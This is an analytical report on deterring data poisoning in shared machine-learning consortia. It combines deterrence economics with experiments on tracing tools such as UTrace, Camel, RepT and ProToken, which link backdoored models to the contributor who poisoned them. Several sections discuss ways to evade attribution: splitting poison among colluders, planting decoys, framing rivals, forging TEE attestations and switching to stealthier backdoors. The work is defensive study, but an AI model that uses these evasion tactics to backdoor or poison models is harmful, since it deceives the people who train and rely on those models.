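The committee has strictly better information than before. It could restore the old attack rate by treating both kinds of evidence alike, but it will not want to once it sees that the proof is missing. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty usually weakens deterrence, because a defender that is nearly certain who attacked already punishes almost every time. A defender that suffers enough from each attack would be better off without the extra information.

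This could happen in a consortium that can sometimes recover the poisoned records. Members might come to expect those records in every case and dismiss a statistical trace that comes without them, even if they used to accept traces of the same quality.

### Who gets framed

A poisoner can also try to make its attack look like someone else's. Baliga and colleagues model this by allowing one attacker to imitate the others. Other things being equal, this attacker imitates a rival more often if the rival is more aggressive, or if the rival's attacks are easier to detect, identify or imitate.

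A rival whose attacks are easy to identify makes a better scapegoat. When such a rival attacks, the signal nearly always points to it, so the committee readily believes any signal that points to it. In a consortium, the member most likely to be framed would be one with a bad reputation and distinctive data, such as a bank whose transactions come mostly from one region. The committee knows that others may be imitating this member, so it may hesitate to punish the member even when it is guilty.

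Confidentiality probably makes it harder to frame a rival. A poisoner cannot easily imitate records it has never seen, and in a system such as CalTrain it would need the rival's key to submit data in the rival's name. Reporting errors selectively, which UTrace warns about, would be an easier way to incriminate the rival.

### Committing to a sanctions rule

So far the committee has decided each case on its merits, after the attack has happened. Punishment can no longer prevent that attack, so the committee ignores the value of deterrence and tends to punish too little. If it can commit to a rule in advance, every contributor attacks less often or just as often as before. A contract under which a contributor automatically forfeits a bond would be such a commitment.

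The best rule is not harsher after every signal. In another example, a contributor can poison the model in half of all rounds, and its gain from doing so is equally likely to be a quarter of the sanction or all of it. The tool raises a weak alarm with probability 1/3, whether the contributor is guilty or honest, and a strong alarm after 1/2 of poisonings and 1/6 of honest rounds. In half of cases the committee must be more than 40% sure of guilt before it imposes the sanction, and in the other half it must be more than 80% sure.

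| | No rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment after a weak alarm | 1/2 | 0 |
| Punishment after a strong alarm | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| p − f | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Contributor poisons the model | at every opportunity | only when its gain is large |
| Chance of guilt after a weak alarm | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of guilt after a strong alarm | 75% | 50% |

The rule halves the number of attacks. Punishment after a weak alarm cannot deter anyone, since a member who stays honest is no less likely to trigger one. Without a rule, the committee still punishes after many weak alarms, because poisoning is so common that each one leaves a 50% chance of guilt.

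The last row of the table shows that when deterrence makes attacks rarer, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. Under the best rule, half of the contributors punished after a strong alarm are innocent, and the committee must sometimes punish when it would rather not. Members might accept such a rule when they sign the contract, then fight it in court when it is applied to them.

A fixed rule also removes the spillover between contributors. If the sanction depends only on the trace and not on anyone's reputation, a contributor gains nothing when suspicion shifts to somebody else. The spillover could return if the members revised the rule to focus on an aggressive member. Baliga and colleagues advise a defender to be toughest on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. These are attackers whose actions leave clear signals, or who are nearly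 indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

In the model, adding a more severe sanction always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a committee with doubts may choose the milder one. A consortium that can only expel poisoners might therefore deter more poisoning than one that can also issue warnings. A consortium with both sanctions could avoid this problem by specifying in advance which evidence leads to which sanction.

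### Where the model fits a consortium and where it does not

The model allows only one attack at a time. Its results carry over to simultaneous attacks if the gains and losses from each attack add up and each attack produces an independent signal. But poisoned data from two members would go into the same trained model and could contribute to the same wrong answers. A tracing tool might then give each culprit a lower score than if it had attacked alone.

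The assumption that the defender gains from punishing the guilty is more doubtful. Countries may retaliate to stop an attack in progress or to protect their reputations, but consortium members that expel a contributor lose its future data and may have to fight it in court. If they would lose more than they gain, the committee will not punish the culprit even with perfect attribution, unless the contract requires it to. Letting the members divide the culprit's bond would give them a reason to punish, but they would also profit from punishing innocent contributors. Sending the money to a third party would be safer. The model also treats the defender and the attackers as separate, but a poisoner may sit on the consortium's committee and vote on who is to blame.

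Contributors in the model know how good the committee's information is. If the committee could improve its tracing secretly, it could only benefit, because contributors would behave as before and its punishments would be more accurate. Baliga and colleagues expect the same good and bad effects when attackers have only a rough idea of the defender's abilities. Contributors to a consortium would probably know at least that much, because they have to agree on the code that processes their data.

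The committee must also estimate roughly how often each contributor would cheat. Countries can base such estimates on past cyberattacks, but a new consortium has no record of poisoning. Its members might base their guesses on commercial rivalry or prejudice, and a wrong guess would protect a poisoner they trust.

The model does not cover collusion. It assumes that each attacker decides alone and gains nothing from another's attack. Two colluding members could each supply half of the poison, such as 125 of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, and UTrace might then miss both. If the risk of a false accusation is negligible, splitting the poison is safer for the pair only if it more than halves each member's chance of punishment, since two members now risk a sanction for the same total gain. One partner could also submit sloppy but harmless records as a decoy, to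 attract suspicion and make traces to the other less convincing.

### Punishing the whole group

If nobody can identify the poisoner, a consortium could punish every member. Economists first studied this idea for teams whose members cannot observe each other's effort. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) shows that free riding gives such a team a reason to bring in an outsider. If the members always divide the whole result among themselves, each receives only part of the benefit of its own effort, so each does too little. The outsider can run a scheme that does not balance the budget, for example by keeping money that the members forfeit when the team falls short.

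Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied the idea to farms that drain into the same river. The regulator can measure the pollution in the river but not each farm's share. If x is the measured pollution and X is the target, each farm pays

t × (x − X) + k if x is above X, and t × (x − X) if it is not.

The second amount is negative when the river is cleaner than the target, so the farm receives a subsidy. The regulator can use the variable charge t, the fixed penalty k or both. Each farm's payment depends on the total pollution, so a farm cannot pass the cost of its own pollution on to its neighbours. The farms' payments need not add up to the damage. A farm may have to pay because of bad weather or a neighbour's pollution.

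Every member of a consortium would deposit a bond and forfeit it if anyone found a backdoor. The consortium would not need to identify who planted the backdoor, but it would still need to detect it.

The cost to honest members can be high. In the running example, where a poisoner gains €2 million, dropping the identification step raises p from 0.21 to 0.42. But a false alarm about any member then costs all of them their bonds, so with nine members f could rise from 0.01 to about 0.09. The smallest deterrent bond is then €2 million ÷ (0.42 − 0.09), or about €6.1 million, compared with €10 million for an individual penalty. An honest member's expected loss from false alarms rises from €100,000 to about €545,000, even if nobody poisons the model. If somebody does and the members find out, eight innocent organisations lose about €6.1 million each.

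Segerson notes that farmers can escape such a scheme only by giving up farming. Organisations can simply decline to join a consortium.

Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, compare group and individual punishment when one member of a group is guilty. If the authority has no evidence about who it is, fining all n members deters exactly as well as fining one randomly chosen member n times as much. If the authority can improve on a random choice at a reasonable cost, individual punishment is better for deterrence. Group punishment can be better only when detection works badly and the aim is to ensure that the culprit gets a fitting punishment.

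The balance changes if the sanction is capped. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, let the authority choose how many suspects to punish, and show that it may add innocent people to the group when the culprit could not pay a large enough fine alone. Suppose tracing has narrowed the nine members to three equally likely suspects. Ignoring false alarms, punishing one of them at random requires a sanction of about €14.3 million, while punishing all three requires about €4.8 million each. If no member can pay more than €5 million, only punishing all three deters, but this also punishes two innocent members. Dillbary and Miceli stress that they are explaining the logic of collective punishment, not recommending it, and warn that authorities often ignore the harm to innocent people.

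Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution does not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk. Among schemes that keep all the money within the team, a "massacre" contract works in the widest range of cases. It punishes every member but one, so in a consortium it might spare the poisoner.

Group penalties may also encourage members to watch each other or turn in the culprit. Miceli and Segerson point out that people under threat have a reason to hand over somebody, guilty or not, so the authority should demand evidence. Members of a confidential consortium have little evidence to offer except access to their own data. A contract might exempt any member that lets investigators examine its records inside a TEE and penalize only those that refuse. This would help only if the inspection could distinguish poisoned records from clean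 ones.

### Laboratory tests of group penalties

Experiments on group penalties have mostly concerned pollution. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested such penalties on 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and 74 students. Participants played in pairs, and each chose to cut zero to three units of pollution. If the pair cut fewer than four units in total, either both paid a fine or one, picked at random, did. The best outcome for the pair was two units each. In theory, players can settle on this outcome or on one where each cuts only one unit.

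Each group played at least five rounds under one kind of fine and then at least five under the other. The managers started with collective fines, and between 13% and 38% of pairs reached the best outcome in each round. Under random fines, the share was between 50% and 69%. But a group of students that played in the reverse order also did better in the second game, under collective fines, so the improvement seems to come from practice rather than the type of fine. Managers were more cautious than students. When they missed the best outcome, they often cut pollution too much, while students mostly cut it too little. All the managers who paid a random fine cut more pollution afterwards, compared with about half the students. Some participants complained that a random fine was unfair to a player who had met the target.

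Another experiment, *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, compared several ways of regulating pollution with no regulation. A group fine was fairly efficient and reliable, and a tax on total pollution was very efficient, but a tax that became a subsidy when pollution fell below the target left people worse off than no regulation. A consortium would therefore have reason to be wary of group bonuses for clean models. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found that changing the pollution level at which a group tax began did not affect average emissions but made individual decisions less efficient.

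These experiments support the idea that people respond to a penalty that depends on the group's result. But the players wanted to avoid the cost of cutting pollution, and none was trying to sabotage the others. A contributor that wants to hurt its rivals might welcome a group penalty, because poisoning the model would then cost every rival its bond. In the nine-member example, one detected backdoor would cost the other eight almost €49 million.

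## Experiments with tracing tools: how often the guilty contributor is named

In the running example, investigators name the right contributor half the time. In experiments with tracing tools, that rate ranges from nearly 100% to zero, depending on the attack and the number of contributors.

### How the tools link a wrong answer to a contributor

A tracing tool has to keep a record that links the training data to contributors without exposing the data.

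For each training example, CalTrain, the TEE-based system from 2018, stores a fingerprint, the label, the contributor and a hash, which is a short digest that changes if anyone alters the example. The fingerprint is the output of the neural network's second-to-last layer, so two examples have similar fingerprints if the network treats them alike. When a user reports a wrong answer, an investigator computes the fingerprint of the input that caused it and looks for the closest fingerprints among training examples with the same label as the wrong answer. The contributors of those examples become suspects, and the investigator uses the hashes to check whether the records they hand over are the ones they submitted.

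Gu and colleagues tested CalTrain on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it mistake other people for a particular actor. For one photograph with the trigger, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For another, three of the nine were honest labelling errors, photographs of women filed under the actor's name. When the team checked the 1,000 original images under that name, at least 24% showed someone else. A search can therefore return carelessly labelled images alongside poisoned ones. The test produced examples of successful searches, but no overall rate at which CalTrain names the right contributor.

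In *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022) proposed audits that trace a fault to the responsible party while keeping the data private. Camel, a tool of this kind for MPC, uses unlearning to remove one contributor's influence at a time and checks whether the wrong answer goes away. Retraining from scratch without each contributor in turn would take too long, so Camel approximates the result with a short period of further training.

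Unlearning works well with one culprit but can fail with two. Rose and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which two contributors supply the same poison and the model is flexible enough to fit the clean and the poisoned data at once. Training then leads to the same set of best models for any nonzero proportion of poison. Removing one culprit's data leaves the other's, so the backdoor survives and neither culprit appears responsible. Camel's approximation happens to be less vulnerable to this than exact retraining.

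UTrace compares gradients instead. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters during training. UTrace saves a compressed gradient for every example at up to 50 points in the training run. When someone reports a wrong answer, it computes the gradient that would have taught the model that answer, and scores each training example by how closely the two directions match:

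score = sum over the saved points of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The learning rate is the size of the training step at that point. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A contributor's score is the average score of its highest-scoring examples (32 in the image tests), because an average over all its data would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of honest ones. An example's score does not depend on whether another contributor supplied a copy, so a second culprit does not hide the first in the way it can with unlearning.

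The results are sensitive to the number of examples averaged. For a simple backdoor with four culprits, raising the number from 32 to 64 cut the share of culprits named from nearly 100% to less than 40%. For another attack, 256 worked best. An investigator who does not yet know the type of attack cannot know which number to use.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that uses cryptographic commitments to hold contributors to the data they submitted. During training, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to the data each contributor supplied. When someone uses the model, Arc adds the input and the answer to the receipt. An audit must start from a prediction the model really made and use data that match the receipt. Arc also requires audit protocols that identify any party that breaks off the computation, so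 a contract could penalise sabotage of an audit as an offence in itself.

### Naming rates and the sanctions they imply

Rose and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images among ten data owners, made between one and four of them malicious, and split a fixed amount of poison among the malicious owners. They set UTrace's threshold for naming an owner by training models on clean data and choosing a level that gave a 0.1% false-positive rate on those models' ordinary mistakes.

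The team tried four attacks. BadNets plants a simple backdoor using mislabelled images. A subpopulation attack causes errors on a small group of similar images. Witches' Brew causes an error on one chosen image, and Sleeper Agent also plants a backdoor. The last two are harder to spot because the poisoned images have correct labels and look almost normal.

To deter poisoning, the sanction must be at least the poisoner's gain divided by the naming rate. This assumes that someone always notices the error, a correct finding always leads to a penalty, and nobody is falsely accused.

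| Attack | Culprits named when one acts alone | Smallest sanction, as a multiple of the gain | Culprits named when four act together | Smallest sanction, as a multiple of each culprit's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 1.0 | 95.5% | 1.05 |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 1.4 | 24.0% | 4.2 |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 2.0 | 0% | none is enough |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 2.8 | 0.16% | 625 |

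The figure of 625 is very uncertain because a few more correct accusations would change it greatly. All the rates are shares of guilty owners, and every trace began with an error that someone had already noticed. Including the running example's chances of detection (0.6) and enforcement (0.7) raises the multiple for a lone culprit using Sleeper Agent from 2.8 to 6.7, so a gain of €2 million would require a sanction of about €13.5 million.

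Conspirators who share a single gain care about the total penalty they can expect as a group. This depends on how many of them UTrace names on average:

| Attack | One culprit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 3.82 |
| Subpopulation | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| Witches' Brew | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

With BadNets, each extra partner adds almost one full sanction to the group's expected total, while with Witches' Brew each extra partner reduces that total. With Sleeper Agent, the expected total is higher for two or three culprits than for one, but almost zero for four. A group of four could therefore be a greater threat to a consortium than a pair, although a larger group also has more members who might confess.

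UTrace often ranked a guilty owner first even when it named nobody. In the Witches' Brew tests, the owner with the highest score was always guilty, but when there were four culprits, none scored above the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more culprits but also accuse more honest owners. The committee could instead use the ranking to decide whose data to examine first, and penalize an owner only if the examination finds evidence of poisoning. Ranking first would not prove guilt, because some owner always ranks first, even when poisoning did not cause the model's mistake.

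No tool was best against every attack. Against Sleeper Agent, the team's version of unlearning named 79% of lone culprits and 9% of those in groups of four, so the smallest sanctions that would deter them are about 1.3 and 11 times the gain, both much lower than with UTrace. But in the tests with a lone BadNets culprit, unlearning also accused 2.5% of the honest owners. Rose and colleagues then designed backdoors to exploit unlearning's weaknesses. Against one of them, unlearning named 22% of lone culprits, compared with 99% for UTrace. A consortium could run both tools, but it would have to accept false accusations from both.

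The results also depend on the type of data. A BadNets-style backdoor with one culprit was traceable in 83% of cases in a model that judged film reviews, but in only 33% in a malware detector. With four culprits, the rates fell to 34% and 1.6%. Fraud detectors, like the malware detector, usually work on lists of numerical features, so the results for photographs may overstate how often banks could trace a backdoor.

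The ten owners in these tests also had nearly the same mix of classes, whereas the mix differs among members of a real consortium. If one honest bank supplies most of the examples of an unusual kind of payment, its data will probably have the most influence on mistakes about such payments, so the bank may look guilty.

### How false accusations accumulate

Rose and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.1% false-positive rate is per owner or per error. If it is per owner, and there are ten honest owners, the chance that tracing an ordinary mistake leads to at least one of them being named is about 1%. If it is per error, the chance is 0.1%. The difference matters when there are many investigations.

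| Ordinary mistakes investigated | Chance of at least one false accusation if the 0.1% counts owners | Same chance if it counts errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

These figures assume that the accusations are independent, but in practice they might fall repeatedly on one member whose data is unusual. The false accusation rate can also differ from its target. When the team increased the number of owners to 20, UTrace accused 0.4% of the honest owners in one set of attacks, four times the intended rate.

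Suppose the 0.1% applies to owners and the consortium investigates 100 ordinary mistakes. Each honest member then has a 9.5% chance of being accused at least once. A poisoner faces the same risk on top of the risk from its own attack, so false accusations weaken deterrence only slightly. If a member can incur the sanction only once, the smallest sanction that deters a lone culprit using Sleeper Agent rises from 2.8 to 3.1 times the gain. The effect on honest members is more serious. With a gain of €2 million, the sanction would be about €6.3 million, and each honest member would lose about €600,000 on average.

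The consortium could require traces from two separate errors before it punishes anyone. This would make false accusations much rarer, and Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing the stealthier attacks may require more than one error anyway. But Witches' Brew is designed to cause a single wrong answer, so a second error might never appear.

The threshold would also be hard for a consortium to calibrate. The researchers set it by training models on data they knew to be clean. A consortium has no such data unless it trusts some member to supply them, and that member might be the culprit.

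Computing time also limits the number of investigations. Under malicious security, the strict standard for MPC, a trace took about three minutes on a fast local network but more than six hours on a simulated long-distance one. At the slower speed, 1,000 investigations run one after another would take more than eight months. Preparing the records took 1,372 hours, about half as long as Camel's preparation.

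### Tracing in language models

Newer tools can trace the outputs of language models, but most find training examples rather than contributors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which carried a backdoor. Their tool, RepT, combines a model's internal representation of a prompt with how that representation would have to change to produce the answer. It then compares this combination for the bad answer with that for each training example.

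On average, at least 99.9% of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. For six earlier methods the figure was at most 10%, and picking examples at random would have given 5%. Most of those six compare gradients of the model's parameters, as UTrace does, so UTrace's results for images may not carry over to large language models.

RepT would be useful to a consortium that kept a record of who supplied each example, but the experiment did not test matching examples to their suppliers. All the training data were in one place, and all the poisoned examples used the same trigger, so the results do not show how RepT would perform against a poisoner who tried to evade detection.

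Tools such as UTrace also need gradients, which companies training large models usually do not keep, as Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. Their tool, CodeTracer, traces malicious code suggestions without gradients. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour, and a search engine selects training files with similar code. The language model then checks those files for the same flaw. In a confidential consortium, the language model would have to run inside the TEE, and members would have to trust its results without seeing the files.

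*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing tool for federated learning. For each word of a suspicious answer, the tool feeds the same internal signals through selected layers of each member's model and measures how strongly the result favours that word. It then adds up each member's scores over the whole answer and names the member with the highest total.

The tests of ProToken used four models of 270 million to one billion parameters on medical, financial, mathematical and coding tasks. Two of the six members had planted the same backdoor. ProToken's attributions were correct 98.6% of the time on average, with a range of 40% to 100%. Accuracy stayed above 92% in a test with 55 members, 25 of them guilty.

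These rates are not comparable with UTrace's. ProToken was scored as correct if it named any one of the culprits, so random guessing would have succeeded 33% of the time with six members and 45% with 55. The main test used only five inputs per model and task. All of them triggered the backdoor, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. ProToken always ranks some member first, and would do so even for an ordinary mistake that the model had learned before the consortium existed.

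ProToken also needs each member's separate model, which the secure aggregation in Swift's design would hide. The server that keeps those models may itself be involved in the poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that a compromised server can change the weight it gives each member or help a member plant a backdoor.

### When honest data strengthen a poison

Honest data can help cause a backdoor, but the tools are designed on the assumption that the poisoned examples are responsible. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that have little or no effect alone but create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the poison was lists of numbers and the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. With the number of poisoned lists fixed,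 the backdoor grew stronger as the researchers added clean ones.

The suggested explanation is that clean examples provide contrast. If every example of a task is poisoned, the model tends to link the hidden behaviour to the task as a whole. When clean examples of the same task are included, the model learns that the behaviour occurs only with the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and weaker with unrelated examples.

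Consortium members agree on a common format and contribute data for the same task, so they could unknowingly supply this contrast. If the committee tested each member's data separately, the poisoned contribution might look harmless. Unlearning could also point to the wrong member, because removing an honest member's clean examples might weaken the backdoor. Nobody has tested UTrace or Camel on such an attack. A tool that compares individual examples with the bad answer might do better, but the committee would still have to decide whether to blame a member whose data were harmless until the others added theirs.

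Scores that measure how useful each contributor is have a related weakness. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant can inflate its own score without making the model less accurate.

### Whether the records in a TEE can be trusted

Gu and colleagues assumed that nobody could break into the processor, and they left physical attacks on the training server out of their analysis. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology later disclosed a physical attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. It uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. These include attestation keys from fully updated machines, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The stolen keys also undermine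 the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors.

An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false statement about which code is running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers did this with WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers disclosed a month before TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, then forged attestations that Intel's own verification software accepted. The equipment for TEE.fail costs about the same.

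The main danger for a consortium is a dishonest server operator, who could claim to run the agreed code while running a version that records false fingerprints or attaches a rival's name to poisoned data. Even if the operator is honest, an accused member could argue that such tampering might have happened, and the other members or a court might then reject a correct trace. This argument would be strongest if the server were in another member's building.

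CalTrain's method of checking who sent a file also provides weak evidence in such a dispute, because it relies on a key that the contributor has shared with the TEE. Anyone who extracted that key could produce poisoned data that passed as the contributor's own. It would be better for the contributor to sign a digest of its data with a private key that never entered the TEE. The members could keep copies of the signed digests, which would prove what data each contributor submitted, but not that the tracing code ran correctly. To address that second problem, the consortium could place the server with a party that has no stake in the outcome, or avoid TEEs by running the trace in MPC.

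### Displacement to stealthier attacks

A contributor that expects to be caught can switch to an attack that is harder to trace, which is known as displacement. Suppose every attack would earn a lone contributor €2 million, the sanction is €4 million, and detection and enforcement are certain. At UTrace's naming rates, the contributor would lose about €2 million on average with BadNets and about €0.9 million with a subpopulation attack. It would break even with Witches' Brew and gain about €0.6 million with Sleeper Agent. The sanction would therefore deter the simple backdoor, BadNets, but a contributor that knew these rates would switch to Sleeper Agent, which is stealthier.

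The consortium therefore has to set the sanction for the attack that is hardest to trace. A sanction of about €5.7 million would remove a lone contributor's profit from Sleeper Agent. But with that sanction, four contributors who used the same attack and shared the €2 million could together expect to pay only about €36,000. Deterring them would take a sanction of more than €300 million each.

Stealthier attacks take more skill, and Rose and colleagues note that their success varies widely. A lower success rate makes an attack less profitable but may not cause a loss, because a failed attack usually leaves no wrong answer to trace. Some stealthy attacks also achieve less. An error on one chosen input does little for a member that wants marked payments to pass at every bank, although a backdoor like Sleeper Agent's might achieve that.

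Nobody has measured how often poisoners would make this switch, and the naming rates may overstate how often the tool would name a poisoner who knows about it. Rose and colleagues suspect that someone could build a poison whose gradients do not resemble those of the wrong answer, but they leave such attacks to future work. Sleeper Agent predates UTrace, yet it still escaped in almost two-thirds of the tests with a single culprit.

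## Experiments and field studies on how people respond to the risk of being caught

In Becker's condition, better tracing and a larger bond are nearly interchangeable, because doubling either the chance of punishment or its severity roughly doubles the penalty a poisoner expects. Research on crime suggests that people respond to the two differently. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews several decades of this research and finds much stronger evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does.

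### Certainty and severity

Studies of severity compare people who face different sentences for similar crimes. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction for a serious felony can mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser crime. The first group faced much harsher punishment for another offence, and its arrest rate was about 20% lower. Other studies found that the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect in Richmond, Virginia, and that offending in Florida did not clearly drop at 18, when adult courts and their harsher penalties take over.

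The best evidence on the certainty of being caught comes from changes in policing that were not responses to the crime rate. During terror alerts in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Severity still matters when penalties are low. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay. Nagin concludes that the first increases in a sentence probably deter more than later ones. If companies respond in the same way, introducing a penalty for poisoning in a consortium that has none would deter more than doubling an existing €10 million bond.

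Nearly all the evidence on the certainty of punishment concerns the first step, catching the offender. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), by the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. This reflects a lack of research more than a finding that these steps don't matter. The running example treats detection, identification and enforcement alike, but the crime research offers no direct evidence that raising the chance of enforcement deters people.

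Nagin also distinguishes two ways police deter crime. Officers act as sentinels when they prevent a crime by standing where it would happen, and as apprehension agents when they catch the offender afterwards. Nagin considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence and finds little strong evidence that the apprehension role deters. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less.

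In a consortium, the closest thing to a sentinel would be an automatic check of the data inside the TEE before training. Tracing a backdoor to its source is more like detective work, and poisoning resembles fraud more than robbery. But Nagin also notes that better investigations probably do little to raise the risk of capture, so studies of them were unlikely to find a deterrent effect. A tool that identifies nearly every culprit who acts alone, as UTrace did with simple backdoors, could raise a poisoner's risk of being caught far more than better detective work raises a burglar's.

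### Is the advantage of certainty a statistical artefact?

Early studies of US states measured the certainty of punishment as prison admissions or arrests divided by offences, and used it to explain offences per person. Both measures therefore depend on the count of offences. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) explains that errors in that count can create a false sign of deterrence. If a state records too few robberies, its robbery rate looks low and its arrests per robbery look high, even if the risk of arrest deters nobody.

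*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* tests how much this matters, using 1970 data on robbery in 31 states and burglary in 32. In the usual model, a 1% higher arrest rate was associated with 1.87% less robbery, and 1% more time in prison with 0.68% less. The paper then entered the numbers of arrests, convictions and offences separately. Arrests and convictions no longer had a detectable effect on either crime, but 1% more time in prison was still associated with 0.40% less robbery and 0.28% less burglary.

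This reanalysis is itself flawed because it uses the number of offences to help explain the offence rate, which leaves little for arrests to explain, and because its sample of about 30 states is small. The objection also does not apply to the studies of terror alerts and patrols, which do not use the suspect ratio. Those studies show that certainty matters, but they did not vary the length of sentences, so they cannot show how much certainty outweighs severity.

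Companies could also differ from street criminals in their attitudes to risk. In Becker's theory, the certainty of punishment matters more to people who like risk, while its severity matters more to people who dislike it. A company that wants to avoid a ruinous loss might therefore respond to a larger bond more strongly than the crime research suggests.

### The risk that contributors perceive

A tracing tool deters only contributors who know about it and believe that it works. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews studies that ask people how likely they think punishment is. Perceived risk often differs greatly from actual risk, and it usually has only a weak effect on behavior. In a study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Nagin describes another study in which young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car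 theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age for adult courts, but their self-reported offending did not clearly change.

Tyler cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. In the running example, p is 0.21, which is below this threshold, and perfect identification would raise it to 0.42. At UTrace's naming rate for a lone contributor using Sleeper Agent, p would be about 0.15. But the threshold comes from research on individuals, and a company with lawyers and risk managers would be less likely to ignore a 15% chance of losing €10 million.

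Publicity can raise perceived risk for a while. When authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, but they returned to their old level once drivers realised that the risk of being caught was still low. Contributors to a consortium would probably learn the true risk sooner, because they could run the agreed tracing code on their own attacks and measure how often it finds the source. Exaggerating the code's accuracy would therefore not work for long, but contributors would also quickly come to believe in code that performed well.

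Sousa (2010) found in a laboratory game that sanctions could not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and players seldom saw free riders punished. Sousa concluded that people fear a punishment only if they see it used. A new consortium may go years without a poisoning case to punish. It could instead plant a harmless backdoor in a test model and show members whether its attribution tool identifies the right source.

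### Warnings to computer intruders

Several randomised experiments have tested threats of punishment on people who break into computers. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up, at a US university, decoy computers that let intruders in after a number of failed passwords. Of the 86 computers in the first experiment, 42 showed a message warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties and that the institution might pass evidence to the police. The message shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often.

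Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, used a shorter message that said only that the system was under surveillance. Intruders broke into 660 computers over seven months. The team reports that the message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and calls this modest support for deterrence. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime-prevention programmes, rates such banners "Ineffective", noting that the message did not significantly reduce the share of first visits in which intruders typed commands, or the share of computers to which they returned.

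In a third experiment, Testa and colleagues recorded 553 intrusions in which somebody typed commands. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a warning reduced the number of commands entered by intruders with ordinary accounts but had no effect on those with administrator credentials. The wording of the warning may matter too. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Jones that compared three messages. A moral appeal reduced intruders' activity, while a legal threat and a vague threat increased it.

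An anonymous intruder has little reason to believe a warning banner, whereas a consortium contributor has signed a contract under its own name and may have deposited a bond. These weak results are therefore better evidence about empty threats than about attribution. The results also come from intruders who break into whatever computer they find. Maimon told START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, that the findings do not extend to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. A bank that poisons a shared fraud detector would be closer to those hackers.

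Warnings have had mixed results outside computing too. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which warnings reduced tax evasion and unsafe driving but had no effect on prostitution. Taxpayers are a better comparison for contributors than intruders are, because the tax authority knows who taxpayers are and can audit what they submit. Tyler points out that income is hard to hide when tax is withheld from it, but not when it is paid in cash. A bank consortium might have a similar safeguard for some of its data, since a payment between two members appears in both banks' records. Comparing those records inside the TEE could reveal a payment that only one bank reported.

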